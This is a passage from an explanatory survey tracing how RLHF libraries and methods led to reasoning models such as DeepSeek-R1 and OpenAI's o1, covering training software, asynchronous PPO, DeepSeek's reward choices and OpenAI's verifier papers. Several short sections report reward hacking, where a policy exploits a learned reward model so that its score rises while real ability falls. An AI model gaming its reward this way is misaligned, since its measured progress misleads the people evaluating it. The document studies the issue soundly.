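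DeepSpeed-Chat, Microsoft's RLHF library, has a looser connection to reasoning models. The OpenRLHF and HybridFlow papers both use it as a baseline for comparison. OpenRLHF's developers fixed some of DeepSpeed-Chat's bugs before timing it, and their own library was still 1.8 to 2.5 times faster. HybridFlow does share one of DeepSpeed-Chat's ideas, which is to train and generate on the same GPUs and rearrange the weights between the two stages. DeepSpeed-Chat uses its Hybrid Engine for this, and HybridFlow uses its 3D-HybridEngine. The names suggest a borrowed idea, but Sheng and colleagues devised a new way to divide the weights so that no GPU has to store a spare copy.

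The next three links are firmer, because in each case the developers state that they built on existing code.

Researchers at the company StepFun and Tsinghua University started Open-Reasoner-Zero from OpenRLHF. They report making the trainer more flexible, running generation on the same GPUs as training, and adding the ability to move data out of GPU memory and back. They reused the code without keeping all the settings that OpenRLHF had taken from the InstructGPT recipe. OpenRLHF's list of ways to stabilise PPO includes a KL penalty and a value model that starts from the reward model's weights. Open-Reasoner-Zero had no KL penalty, and its value model started from the base model, with a randomly initialised output layer.

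This link may also help explain why both TRL and Open-Reasoner-Zero divide by response length. Open-Reasoner-Zero's stated starting point was OpenRLHF, so TRL was probably not its direct source, but the division could still have passed from TRL through OpenRLHF.

More reasoning projects used HybridFlow's code than any other library traced here. Its developers, at ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong, released the code as a library named veRL. The paper's title describes an RLHF framework, but six months later DAPO's developers built their reasoning system on veRL. Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025) report in *AReaL* that two other projects, DeepScaleR for mathematics and DeepCoder for programming, also trained with veRL.

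HybridFlow suited these projects partly because Sheng and colleagues wanted users to be able to switch between several existing RLHF algorithms with few edits. Safe-RLHF, for example, adds a second model that scores safety. It needs five more lines of code than PPO, and the extra model can reuse the reward model's code. ReMax has no value model, so the user deletes the lines for that model and adds a second round of generation. A library that already allowed for an extra scorer or a missing value model needed little work to run GRPO with a verifier. The projects may have shared know-how as well as code, since Xibin Wu of ByteDance co-wrote both the OpenRLHF and HybridFlow papers.

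The clearest case of copied code is AReaL, a system from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Ant Group for training reasoning models. Fu and colleagues state that they built it on a framework named ReaLHF, and in May 2025 AReaL's repository still had a folder named realhf. The project's page, Ant Research's *AReaL* (2025), also thanks the teams behind OpenRLHF, veRL, Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO, which is evidence of influence but not of copied code.

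ReaLHF was written to move model weights between GPUs from one step of RLHF to the next, after searching for a fast arrangement. *ReaL* (2024), the paper describing the system, reports up to 3.58 times the throughput of the systems it was compared with. AReaL later put generation and training on separate GPUs, so training no longer had to wait for this rearrangement. Its developers, three of whom had worked on ReaLHF, kept ReaLHF's code but gave up much of the idea behind it.

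### Parts that came from elsewhere

Much of what these libraries contain is general-purpose software that a team with no interest in human feedback could also have used. OpenRLHF combines three such tools: Ray distributes a program over many machines, vLLM generates text quickly, and DeepSpeed spreads the training of one model over many GPUs. Hu and colleagues attribute OpenRLHF's speed advantage over DeepSpeed-Chat mainly to Ray and vLLM. HybridFlow's function for updating the policy is similar to the pretraining scripts in Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's library for training large models, and HybridFlow's developers recommend reusing such scripts.

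The RLHF libraries added the code that coordinates the tools, which earlier reinforcement-learning software couldn't do for large language models. According to Sheng and colleagues, the popular library RLlib was limited to networks of a few hundred megabytes, while the weights of a 70-billion-parameter policy take up 140 gigabytes. Coordinating the tools well was also hard. HybridFlow ran 1.5 to 20.6 times as fast as earlier RLHF systems, even though those systems had access to similar general tools. Anyone who wanted to train a large reasoning model needed code like this, and in 2024 RLHF gave these teams a reason to write it.

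*An unexpected RL Renaissance*, published in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects in the months after R1's release, describes how much existing software helped. People were already training reasoning models with TRL, OpenRLHF, veRL and Open Instruct (the software behind Tülu 3). By contrast, complete replications of RLHF had been rare after ChatGPT appeared, partly because the tools and datasets were missing. Lambert was well placed to see what people were using, but also worked on TRL and Open Instruct, and so is not a neutral witness.

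Some libraries began after the turn to reasoning. Lambert lists slime, which the developers of the GLM models use, and SkyRL, which is designed for agents that act over many turns. According to *Relax* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2026), slime connects Megatron to SGLang, another fast text generator, through a shared store of prompts and rollouts. PRIME-RL's developers built it from scratch to train on computers in many places.

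These projects show that a capable team can assemble a working system from general parts. They are weaker evidence that the earlier libraries were unnecessary, because by 2025 anyone could read several working examples before starting, and a later project may still have borrowed from earlier ones.

### What long responses forced engineers to rebuild

The RLHF loop alternates between generating a batch of responses and updating the policy. Each batch takes as long as its longest response, which matters little when every response is a few paragraphs. Slides for a conference talk on *AReaL* give the example of a batch in which one prompt takes two hours and the others take ten minutes each. If four GPUs handle one prompt each, three of them sit idle for 110 minutes, and the group is busy only 31% of the time. Adding GPUs doesn't shorten the two hours, and it makes generation less efficient because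 each GPU has fewer responses to work on at once.

Fu and colleagues removed the wait by making the system asynchronous. Three quarters of the GPUs generate text continuously, and the rest update the policy whenever enough rollouts have arrived. When new weights are ready, the generating GPUs pause mid-response, load the weights, and continue where they stopped. A single chain of thought can therefore contain tokens from several versions of the policy.

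The basic design comes from game-playing systems such as IMPALA, which DeepMind published in 2018. In these actor-learner systems, many processes play a game while another learns from the results. Fu and colleagues credit this research, including the systems that learned to play Dota 2 and StarCraft II. They also cite earlier asynchronous experiments in RLHF, which used shorter responses. Human-feedback researchers had therefore started to borrow the idea before reasoning models increased the need for it.

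Asynchronous training has a cost, because some rollouts come from an outdated policy. AReaL limits this lag by refusing to start a new rollout unless

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N-1}{B} \right\rfloor \le i + \eta,$$

where $N$ is the total number of rollouts including the new one, $B$ is the number in a training batch, $i$ is the number of updates so far, and $\eta$ is the permitted lag. The brackets mean rounding down. Take batches of 2,048 rollouts and a lag of 4. After 10 updates, the system can have started at most 15 batches, or 30,720 rollouts. Training has used 10 of those batches, so no more than five are waiting or unfinished. With a lag of 0, only one batch can be in progress, and the system goes back to alternating.

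PPO also needs a change. In its ratio $w_t$, the policy that generated the batch does two jobs: it corrects for the fact that the data are old, and it sets the center of the clipping range. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when an old version of the policy wrote it, and later updates have already raised that to 0.20. The ratio is 2, which is above the usual limit of 1.2, so PPO ignores the token if its advantage is positive. AReaL separates the two jobs by maximising

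$$\frac{\pi_{\text{recent}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\,\min\big(u_tA_t,\;\operatorname{clip}(u_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big), \qquad u_t = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{recent}}},$$

where $\pi_{\text{recent}}$ is the policy just before the current training step. The clipped ratio $u_t$ now starts at 1, so the token's probability can rise from 0.20 to 0.24. The factor in front, which is 2 here, makes up for how seldom the old version would have written the token. This formula was also first tested on games.

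Fu and colleagues compared the two versions on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model scored 42.0% when trained without lag. With a lag of up to 4, standard PPO fell to 23.3%, while the new version scored 42.2%. With a lag of up to 8, standard PPO scored 35.7% and the new version 41.0%. Oddly, standard PPO did better with the longer lag, but each figure comes from a single run, so the size of the drop to 23.3% may be partly bad luck. Still, the new version scored higher at every lag they tried.

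The paper reports that AReaL trains up to 2.77 times faster than a synchronous system. AReaL trained a small model in 14.8 hours, while its own synchronous version took 41.0 hours. By the paper's estimate, veRL, the best existing library, needed 33.6 hours, so AReaL was about 2.3 times faster. With a 32-billion-parameter model, it was 1.5 times faster than the best existing library. The synchronous versions reached nearly the same scores, so the loop from RLHF was good enough to train these reasoning models, though slow.

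Most of these systems generate text with one program and train with another. Even with identical weights, the two programs compute slightly different probabilities because they carry out the arithmetic differently. OpenRLHF already worked this way in 2024, using vLLM for generation and DeepSpeed for training, but long responses make the differences a more serious problem. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, treats this mismatch as one of the main difficulties of training at scale and notes that the exact correction stops working on long responses.

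The exact correction multiplies together the probability ratios of all the tokens in a response. If each ratio were 0.1% too high, the product would be about 10% too high after 100 tokens and too high by a factor of about 22,000 after 10,000 tokens. Real errors partly cancel, but a few responses can still get extremely large or small weights.

Engineers have found partial remedies. MiniMax found that one cause of the mismatch in its M1 model was the low numerical precision of the last layer, and computing that layer with 32-bit numbers made the two sets of probabilities agree again. In mixture-of-experts models, the two programs may also send the same token through different parts of the network. Routing replay records which parts the generator used and makes the trainer use them too. In tests by Xiaohongshu, the social-media company that develops the Relax engine, this slowed Relax by 1.9%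 and veRL by 32%. Xiaohongshu had an interest in the result, but the gap suggests that a library designed before this problem became prominent can slow down substantially when adapted to handle it.

### The growth in computing

While engineers were rebuilding the software, the training runs became much larger. Lambert compares the GPU-hours that three open-weight models used for pretraining and for reinforcement learning.

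| Model | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | About 5% |
| Beam (October 2026) | Under 4.1 million | About 7.1 million | More than 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | About 0.11 million (estimate) | About 0.44 million | About 4 times (estimate) |

Reflection AI pitched Beam, its 501-billion-parameter model, as needing fewer tokens per task than other models of its size, Marshall reported in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (2026). Beam's reinforcement learning ran on 10,500 GPUs for four weeks and produced more than 100 million rollouts. The equivalent stage for InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts.

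These ratios compare GPU-hours, which overstate reinforcement learning's share of the arithmetic because it spends much of its time generating text, and that uses GPUs less fully than pretraining does. Inkling's pretraining figure is an estimate because its developer, Thinking Machines, gave the duration but not the number of GPUs. Inkling's high ratio also reflects unusually light pretraining, since its reinforcement learning took only about a sixteenth as many GPU-hours as Beam's. These caveats are far too small to account for a change from 5% to more than 170%.

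The balance between generation and training within reinforcement learning has also shifted. In OpenRLHF's test with a 7-billion-parameter policy, generation took about 1.5 times as long as the training updates. For Olmo 3, an open reasoning model from November 2025, generation used 5 to 14 times as much computing as training, and the training GPUs were idle about 75% of the time. The two ratios aren't directly comparable, because the first measures time and the second computing, but generation has clearly become the main use of computing.

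The value of a free library also depends on the size of the run. For a run the size of Beam's, software that is 10% more efficient saves roughly 700,000 GPU-hours, which can justify hiring engineers to write a system from scratch, an option a university group doesn't have. The reuse of RLHF libraries by open projects is therefore weak evidence about whether the largest laboratories needed to reuse them.

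### What was left of the older design in 2026

The roles in the 2024 loop are still recognisable in Relax, which came out in April 2026 and runs the policy, the value model and text generation as separate services. If the value model crashes, the system restarts it alone, while a crash in the policy or the generator requires a wider restart. A single setting controls the permitted lag, so users can choose fully asynchronous training or strict alternation without changing the code. On a 4-billion-parameter model, the asynchronous mode was 1.76 times as fast as alternating on shared GPUs, and both reached the same reward.

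Developers have changed how they describe the libraries more than they have changed the training loop. Ant Group now describes *AReaL* as infrastructure for "large-scale reasoning and agentic models", although it grew out of an RLHF system. Lambert describes OpenRLHF as a framework for both RLHF and RLVR. Developers also use both methods to train a single model. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano in December 2025 with supervised fine-tuning, verifier rewards from several environments, and human feedback.

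Most reasoning projects dropped the KL penalty for short mathematics problems, but some developers have started using it again to keep training stable when an agent works through a long task and learns from outdated rollouts. Lambert gives Composer 2, from the coding company Cursor, as an example.

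## DeepSeek's published record: from DeepSeekMath to R1

DeepSeek, the Chinese company that made R1, also published papers on the models that led up to it. From February 2024 to January 2025, the company kept the same optimiser but changed the source of the reward.

### A learned reward without human judges

GRPO's first experiments used learned reward models. For *DeepSeekMath*, DeepSeek sampled 64 solutions from the policy for each of about 144,000 questions related to the GSM8K and MATH benchmarks, and scored them with a reward model built on its own 7-billion-parameter base model. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH.

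The reward model learned from labels that a program produced by checking answers, though, not from people comparing these solutions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had introduced the method two months earlier in *Math-Shepherd* to score every step of a solution without paying people to read it. They cut a solution off after a given step, had another language model finish it eight times, and compared the final answers with the stored one. The step's *soft* label is the fraction of the eight answers that were correct, and its *hard* label is 1 if any were.

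In the earlier example of summing the primes below 20, a solution might begin by counting 1 as a prime. If seven continuations carry the error through to 78 and one corrects it and reaches 77, the soft label is 0.125 but the hard label is 1, so a bad step counts as a good one. Wang and colleagues knew their labels were noisy, but they trained on the hard version because it let them use ordinary language-model software. With PPO, their reward model raised the GSM8K score of Mistral-7B, an open model, from 77.9% to 84.1%, while a reward model that scored only whole solutions raised it to 81.8%. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that automatic step labels can be less reliable than judgments by people or by language models.

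This reward model does the same job as InstructGPT's, but the idea of judging a step by where it is likely to lead came from Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo used. Wang and colleagues, who adapted the idea, also trained their model on right-or-wrong labels instead of comparisons. If DeepSeek did the same, one of its arguments for GRPO, that reward models learn from comparisons, didn't apply to the reward model in GRPO's first experiments.

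The optimiser has a clearer link to human feedback. *DeepSeekMath* describes PPO as widely used to fine-tune language models and cites InstructGPT for both this and the KL penalty. It then removes the value model and moves the penalty to produce GRPO. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the same history. By DeepSeek's own account, GRPO is a modified version of the PPO used in RLHF, so it satisfies the test of descent.

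*DeepSeekMath* also compares six training methods, but none uses the combination that later produced R1-Zero, which was GRPO with rewards from checking answers directly. GRPO and PPO appear only with a reward model. One of the methods that does check answers directly, online rejection sampling, trains only on the policy's correct solutions. GRPO beat it on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, but GRPO also makes wrong solutions less likely, which rejection sampling doesn't do, so the result doesn't show whether the learned reward helped. In February 2024, DeepSeek had a working verifier and was using it to train a reward model, and the paper's suggestions for future work on rewards are all about building better reward models.

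### From compiler results to rules

DeepSeek made the same choice for programming four months later, and this time it tested the alternative. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) used about 40,000 mathematics and coding prompts, with test cases for each coding prompt. A compiler could have supplied a reward of 0 or 1, but some prompts had too few tests to catch every wrong program. DeepSeek therefore trained a reward model on the compiler's results and used that model's scores as the reward. On two in-house sets of LeetCode problems, training with the reward model gave clearly better results than training with the raw compiler signal.

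For instance, a reward model trained on many failed programs could give a low score to the earlier Fibonacci function that always returns 55, even if it passes the tests.

More recent evidence supports DeepSeek's result. *CodeScaler* (2026) compares rewards for GRPO on 24,000 coding problems. A reward model trained on verified solutions beat direct testing, but a general-purpose reward model and another made for code did not. A learned reward can therefore improve on a verifier if its training data are good enough.

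*DeepSeek-Coder-V2* also mentions that DeepSeek-V2, the general model it grew out of, used GRPO. That settles V2's optimiser but not its rewards.

By December 2024, DeepSeek had changed how it checked programs. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3's training used rule-based checks wherever possible, including compiler tests for LeetCode problems, the same kind of problem on which the reward model had outperformed compiler feedback in June. The report says rules are harder to exploit, but it gives no new comparison between them and a reward model.

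DeepSeek still used a reward model for everything else in V3's training. When a correct answer could be worded in many ways, the reward model judged whether the response matched it. For creative writing and similar prompts, it scored the response without a reference answer. To reduce reward hacking, DeepSeek trained the reward model on preference data that included the reasoning behind each score. The report doesn't specify whether people or models made the preference judgments. For open-ended questions, DeepSeek also had V3 evaluate responses several times and combined the results by voting. On a benchmark for reward models, using six votes raised V3's score from 87.0 to 89.6.

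The table includes the two R1 models for comparison.

| Model | Reward for mathematics and code | Preference data | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath (February 2024) | Reward model trained on checked answers; mathematics only | None from people | GRPO |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 (June 2024) | Reward model trained on compiler results and correct answers | None from people | GRPO |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | Rules where possible, otherwise a reward model | Yes, for open-ended prompts | GRPO |
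| R1-Zero (January 2025) | Rules only | None | GRPO |
| R1 (January 2025) | Rules | Yes, in the last stage | GRPO |

In DeepSeek's record, a learned reward is therefore not necessarily based on human preferences. The company used reward models to train reasoning before it used rules alone, but the labels for those reward models came from answer keys and compilers. These papers describe no predecessor of its reasoning models that learned mathematics from human preferences.

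### R1-Zero: rules from start to finish

R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had been through pretraining but none of V3's later training. DeepSeek skipped training on demonstrations because its researchers suspected that human examples would limit what the model tried. They gave the model a short template asking for reasoning followed by an answer, and rewarded it with equal weight for a correct answer and for putting the reasoning inside the required tags.

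The prompts covered mathematics, programming, science and logic. To make checking reliable, DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs and used multiple-choice questions for science. In each round, the policy generated 8,192 responses, 16 per question, and DeepSeek split them into 16 batches, one for each update. DeepSeek ran 10,400 updates in all. After 8,200 of them, it doubled the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and response length jumped.

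R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent as at the start, although nobody had shown the model examples of self-correction during this training.

DeepSeek kept the inherited KL penalty but made it much weaker. It set the coefficient to 0.001, compared with 0.04 for DeepSeekMath, and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 updates. The penalty therefore compared the policy with a fairly recent version of itself and did not limit how far R1-Zero could move from V3-Base overall. DeepSeek's researchers also preferred GRPO's way of applying the penalty because InstructGPT's token-by-token version adds up over a longer response, which could discourage the long chains of thought they wanted.

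R1-Zero was a poor assistant. Training on verifiable problems had made it much better at mathematics but worse at following instructions. On a test of following precise instructions, it scored 46.6%, below the 58.6% of the base model it started from. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges answers to everyday requests, it scored 24.7, while the finished V3 scored 70.0. It also mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought.

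### The four stages of R1

DeepSeek built R1 to fix these problems. It started again from V3-Base and alternated between supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate examples, and reinforcement learning.

1. DeepSeek collected correct solutions from R1-Zero. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. Fine-tuning on several thousand of these examples produced a checkpoint called Dev1.
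2. Reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards produced Dev2. DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the text more readable but slightly lowered coding scores in a separate test.
3. Dev2 wrote solutions to a large set of problems, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones. For some problems that rules couldn't check, V3 compared the solution with the stored answer. DeepSeek then fine-tuned V3-Base on about 600,000 of these examples and 200,000 on other subjects, partly reused from V3, to get Dev3.
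4. A second round of reinforcement learning used rules for reasoning problems and reward models for general requests. The result was R1.

The next table shows what each stage did to three of the scores. The Codeforces column estimates the model's rating on a competitive-programming site.

| Checkpoint | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1444 | 24.7 |
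| Dev1 | 59.0% | 1534 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | 74.0% | 1687 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | 78.1% | 1746 | 62.1 |
| R1 | 79.8% | 2029 | 87.6 |

The human-edited examples made the model's output easier to read but reduced its AIME score by 19 points, a drop the researchers attribute to the small size of the dataset. Reinforcement learning then recovered most of the loss. R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on some tests, with 71.5% against 75.8% on doctoral-level science questions and 78.8% against 88.1% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad.

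R1's training formula clearly descends from PPO, but the training also made little use of clipping, a main feature of PPO that limits each update. In the first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set the clipping parameter $\varepsilon$ to 10, whereas 0.2 is usual. Clipping then takes effect only when a token with a positive advantage has become more than 11 times as likely. The lower limit on the probability ratio is −9, which has no effect because the ratio can't be negative. The researchers found that tighter limits cut off the gradient from too many tokens.

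### Where preference learning remained

In the last stage, DeepSeek trained two reward models for general requests. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses. This model had the same architecture as R1, with an added output for a single score, much as in InstructGPT. DeepSeek trained the safety model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe.

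V3, rather than people, chose the better response in each of the 66,000 pairs. DeepSeek showed it each pair four times, in random order to keep it from favouring whichever response came first, and averaged its judgments. It kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than one point, and matched the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses across the dataset to avoid rewarding length. V3's own training had used preference data, so any human preferences reached this reward model indirectly, through V3. This is still preference learning, but it fits the term "human feedback" only loosely.

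It also took up little of the training. The last stage had 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the final 400 because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero, R1 and their training examples took 147,000 GPU-hours, of which R1's own training took 41,000. If the last stage had used all 41,000, divided equally among its steps, the 400 steps would have taken fewer than 10,000 GPU-hours, or about 7% of the total. The real share is probably lower, since the 41,000 also covered an earlier round of reinforcement learning.

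Over this last stage, AlpacaEval rose from 62.1 to 87.6, while AIME rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%, about half a problem out of 30. These scores are consistent with the preference rewards having made R1 pleasant to use without improving its reasoning. But DeepSeek reports no scores from step 1,300, just before the preference rewards began, so some of the AlpacaEval gain could have come earlier in the stage. The Codeforces rating also rose by 283 points, probably more because of the rule-based rewards for programming than the preference rewards.

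The AlpacaEval score had also risen from 24.7 to 62.1 before any preference reward was used. Most of that gain came with the first set of edited examples. Supervised examples are the first step of the InstructGPT recipe, so R1's manner came at least partly from that step, as well as from preference learning.

R1's score on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, rose from 75.6 to 92.3 in the last stage, but there is a further reason for caution about this gain. When V3 judged the 66,000 pairs, DeepSeek gave it instructions in Arena-Hard's format, so R1 trained on a reward that resembled the test. Votes by people are better evidence. On Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare anonymous answers, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in January 2025, after an adjustment for style and length. That supports the claim that people liked the finished model, although it doesn't show which stage was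 responsible.

### Why DeepSeek rejected learned rewards for reasoning

DeepSeek's researchers give two reasons for not using a reward model on reasoning problems: a policy can learn to exploit the reward model during long training, and they wanted to avoid the extra work of retraining the reward model as the policy changed. They had tried such retraining on a small scale in *DeepSeekMath*, using the policy's new solutions mixed with 10% old data, and found that it helped, especially the first time.

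DeepSeek also tried scoring individual reasoning steps, as in Math-Shepherd, and lists this among its failed attempts. It was hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to tell whether one was correct. Automatic labels weren't good enough, and human labels would have been too expensive at this scale. DeepSeek adds that the failure doesn't prove the approach can't work.

The published evidence of reward hacking is narrower than the argument it supports. *DeepSeek-R1* shows one training run with the helpfulness reward model, in which the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell. This shows that maximising the helpfulness score can damage programming ability, but not that a reward model trained on correct and incorrect programs would fail in the same way. Even the helpfulness run may not be an example of reward hacking, because a model may get worse at programming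 when it trains on something else. To show reward hacking, DeepSeek would have needed to report that people liked the responses less as the score rose.

A better test would have trained one policy with the compiler and another with a correctness reward model for thousands of updates, then compared their true accuracy. In DeepSeek's closest published comparison, from June 2024, the reward model performed better, but that experiment may have been too short for reward hacking to appear. DeepSeek's change of approach may well have been right, but its papers give little evidence for it.

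DeepSeek's researchers found that a language model was also a robust grader when it could compare a response with a stored answer, at least when that answer was a phrase or a sentence. For reasoning, they avoided neural networks that scored a response without such an answer.

### One framework for both kinds of reward

An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* describes the software as four modules. The rollout module generates responses with vLLM, the general-purpose program that OpenRLHF also uses. The inference module runs the reward model and the reference model on the finished responses. A third module computes rule-based rewards by running code, matching answers and checking formats. It needs no GPU memory but can be slow, so it runs in parallel with the first two.

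The training module loads the policy, plus a value model if the algorithm needs one, and updates the weights. It supports PPO, GRPO and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without rollouts or a separate reward model. When a module finishes, the framework moves its models out of GPU memory to make room for the next module.

R1-Zero's training did not use the reward model, the value model or DPO, so DeepSeek clearly built the framework for more than R1-Zero. The design suits V3's earlier training, which combined learned and rule-based rewards in one run. But the paper doesn't give the code's history, so DeepSeek could have added a verifier to an existing RLHF system or planned for both from the beginning. Some of the framework's speed came from other work. For example, its method for spreading training over many GPUs came from V3's pretraining.

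In this design, the reward model and the verifier are in separate modules, so the rest of the system would have worked without the reward model. R1-Zero did depend on the code for generating text and updating weights, but any reinforcement learning on a model of this size would have required such code.

### Who brought what

*DeepSeek-R1* ends its main text with an unusually specific list of contributions. Junxiao Song proposed GRPO, wrote the first version and introduced rule-based rewards for mathematics. Peiyi Wang and Runxin Xu refined the algorithm. Wang and Daya Guo showed that rewards for final answers could produce long chains of thought, and created R1-Zero together. Zhibin Gou proposed the very loose clipping. Six others built the reinforcement-learning system, and Zhuoshu Li and Yu Wu led the data labeling for the whole project.

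Several of these people had worked on DeepSeek's earlier reasoning projects. Guo was the first author of the paper on DeepSeek's first coding model. Wang, then an intern at DeepSeek, was the first author of *Math-Shepherd*, a paper on scoring every step, and Xu was a co-author. About a year later, Wang helped show that scoring the final answer was enough.

This makes it likely that much of the know-how behind R1-Zero came from DeepSeek's own work on mathematics and code. The contribution statement doesn't credit anyone with bringing in methods from a human-feedback project, but this is weak evidence because such statements record tasks rather than influences. For example, DeepSeekMath credits InstructGPT's version of PPO as a source for Song's GRPO, and the contribution statement doesn't mention it.

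### Different answers for R1-Zero and R1

The published record supports the view that R1-Zero inherited methods from human-feedback training but depended little on that training to work. Its optimiser and KL penalty both came from PPO as human-feedback researchers had used it. But DeepSeek trained it without preference data, a reward model, a value model or demonstrations, and it reached nearly the same AIME score as R1. Human-feedback training as a whole was therefore not necessary for strong reasoning.

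Human feedback could still have mattered in one indirect way. DeepSeek trained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books, and acknowledges that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. OpenAI had trained its chat models with human feedback, so V3-Base may have learned some of their ways of explaining things before R1-Zero's training started.

DeepSeek ran a partial check on this with Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model that Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before o1. The same kind of training brought it to 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. The gain can't have come from copying o1's reasoning. But Qwen's training data could have included text from ChatGPT, which had been public since 2022, so the check doesn't rule out help from models trained with human feedback.

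The quality of the base model mattered a great deal. Early in the project, DeepSeek tried this training on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Neither improved much on the AIME, and both started to repeat themselves as their responses got longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve. The result with Qwen suggests that heavy pretraining on mathematics can partly make up for size.

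R1 also relied on the older human-feedback methods. Its first stage used examples edited by people, and its last stage used a reward model trained on preference pairs. V3, a model already trained on preferences, judged those pairs and wrote some of the other training text. Without these parts, DeepSeek would still have had a strong problem solver, but probably not an assistant that many people wanted to use. Human-feedback methods therefore contributed more to R1's popularity than to its mathematics scores.

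Nobody outside the company can check much of this against the code or the training logs. One version of *DeepSeek-R1* promises to release the training data but gives only the placeholder "xxx" as the address. The paper also omits details that would help answer the counterfactual question, such as which failed experiments led DeepSeek to drop its reward models between June and December 2024, and how far the launch of o1 in September influenced that decision. After the launch, DeepSeek's researchers knew that another laboratory had successfully trained a reasoning model, which made it less risky to spend months trying to train their own.

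## OpenAI's record: what is known about where o1 came from

OpenAI has not published the method it used to train o1. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, noted the lack of detail the week after the launch, and OpenAI has since added only short statements and talks by its staff. Technical papers are the best-documented evidence, but the relevant ones describe earlier projects. Official statements give the company's position but are brief. Researchers describe work they took part in during interviews and recorded talks, though they can't discuss all of it. Press reports and podcast descriptions are weaker still because they are second-hand.

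### Scoring whole solutions

The papers that lead towards o1 start with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), in which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced the GSM8K set of grade-school arithmetic problems and trained models, which they called verifiers, to judge solutions to them. Unlike the checking programs used in RLVR, these verifiers were neural networks that estimated whether a solution was right.

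OpenAI first fine-tuned a GPT-3 model to write solutions. It wrote 100 for each of about 7,500 training problems, and a program labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer. That gave roughly 750,000 labels without anyone reading the solutions. A second model, the verifier, learned to predict the labels. At test time, the first model wrote 100 solutions to a new problem, and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest.

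With a verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning alone looked impractical because, by a rough extrapolation, a model would have needed $10^{16}$ parameters to solve 80% of the problems.

The project used no preference data and no reinforcement learning. Its reference list has none of OpenAI's papers on human feedback, though it includes a paper on a storytelling system that ranked continuations by human preference. But the verifier had much the same design as a reward model, and the same weakness. Accuracy rose as the system chose among more solutions, up to about 400, and then fell, probably because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scored highly.

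The staff overlapped too. John Schulman, first author on the PPO paper, co-wrote the 2021 paper, and at least four of his co-authors also worked on WebGPT, an OpenAI project from the same year that used human feedback to train a model to answer questions with a web browser. The 2021 paper therefore came from people who knew the human-feedback methods well, but it does not credit those methods as an influence.

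### Scoring every step

A solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and a program that checks only the answer will label it correct. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared this kind of labelling, which they call outcome supervision, with process supervision, in which people judge each step.

1. **Solutions.** The researchers started from the base version of GPT-4, before any RLHF, and trained it further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then fine-tuned it to write one step per line.
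2. **Labels.** People marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. The training set held about 800,000 labels, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from the MATH benchmark.
3. **Reward model.** Another copy of the model learned to predict the label after each step. A solution's score was the probability that every step was correct, which the researchers computed by multiplying the probabilities for the separate steps.
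4. **Test.** For each of 500 problems kept out of training, the system chose the highest-scoring of up to 1,860 solutions.

One of the problems concerns a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. A correct solution calls the numerator $x$, reaches $5x = 2(3x-7)$, expands this to $5x = 6x-14$ and gets 14. If the reward model gives each of its six steps a probability of 0.98, the solution's score is the product of these, 0.89. Another solution writes $5x = 6x-7$ at the fifth step and gets 7. If the reward model gives that step 0.05, the whole solution can't score more than 0.05, whatever its other steps score. Multiplying also penalizes length, since a correct solution with 40 steps at 0.98 each would score 0.45.

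To make the labels more useful, the researchers mostly showed people wrong solutions that the current reward model rated highly. They estimated that this made each label about 2.6 times as valuable, based on a simulation with smaller models.

The process-supervised model picked a correct answer for 78.2% of the problems. In a talk on the same work, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, Lightman (2023) reported 72.4% for an outcome-supervised model and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models learned from different solutions, and the outcome model had about ten times as many, so 78.2% and 72.4% aren't directly comparable. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with small models trained on identical solutions, using their large reward model in place of human labelers. Process supervision gave better results at every dataset size.

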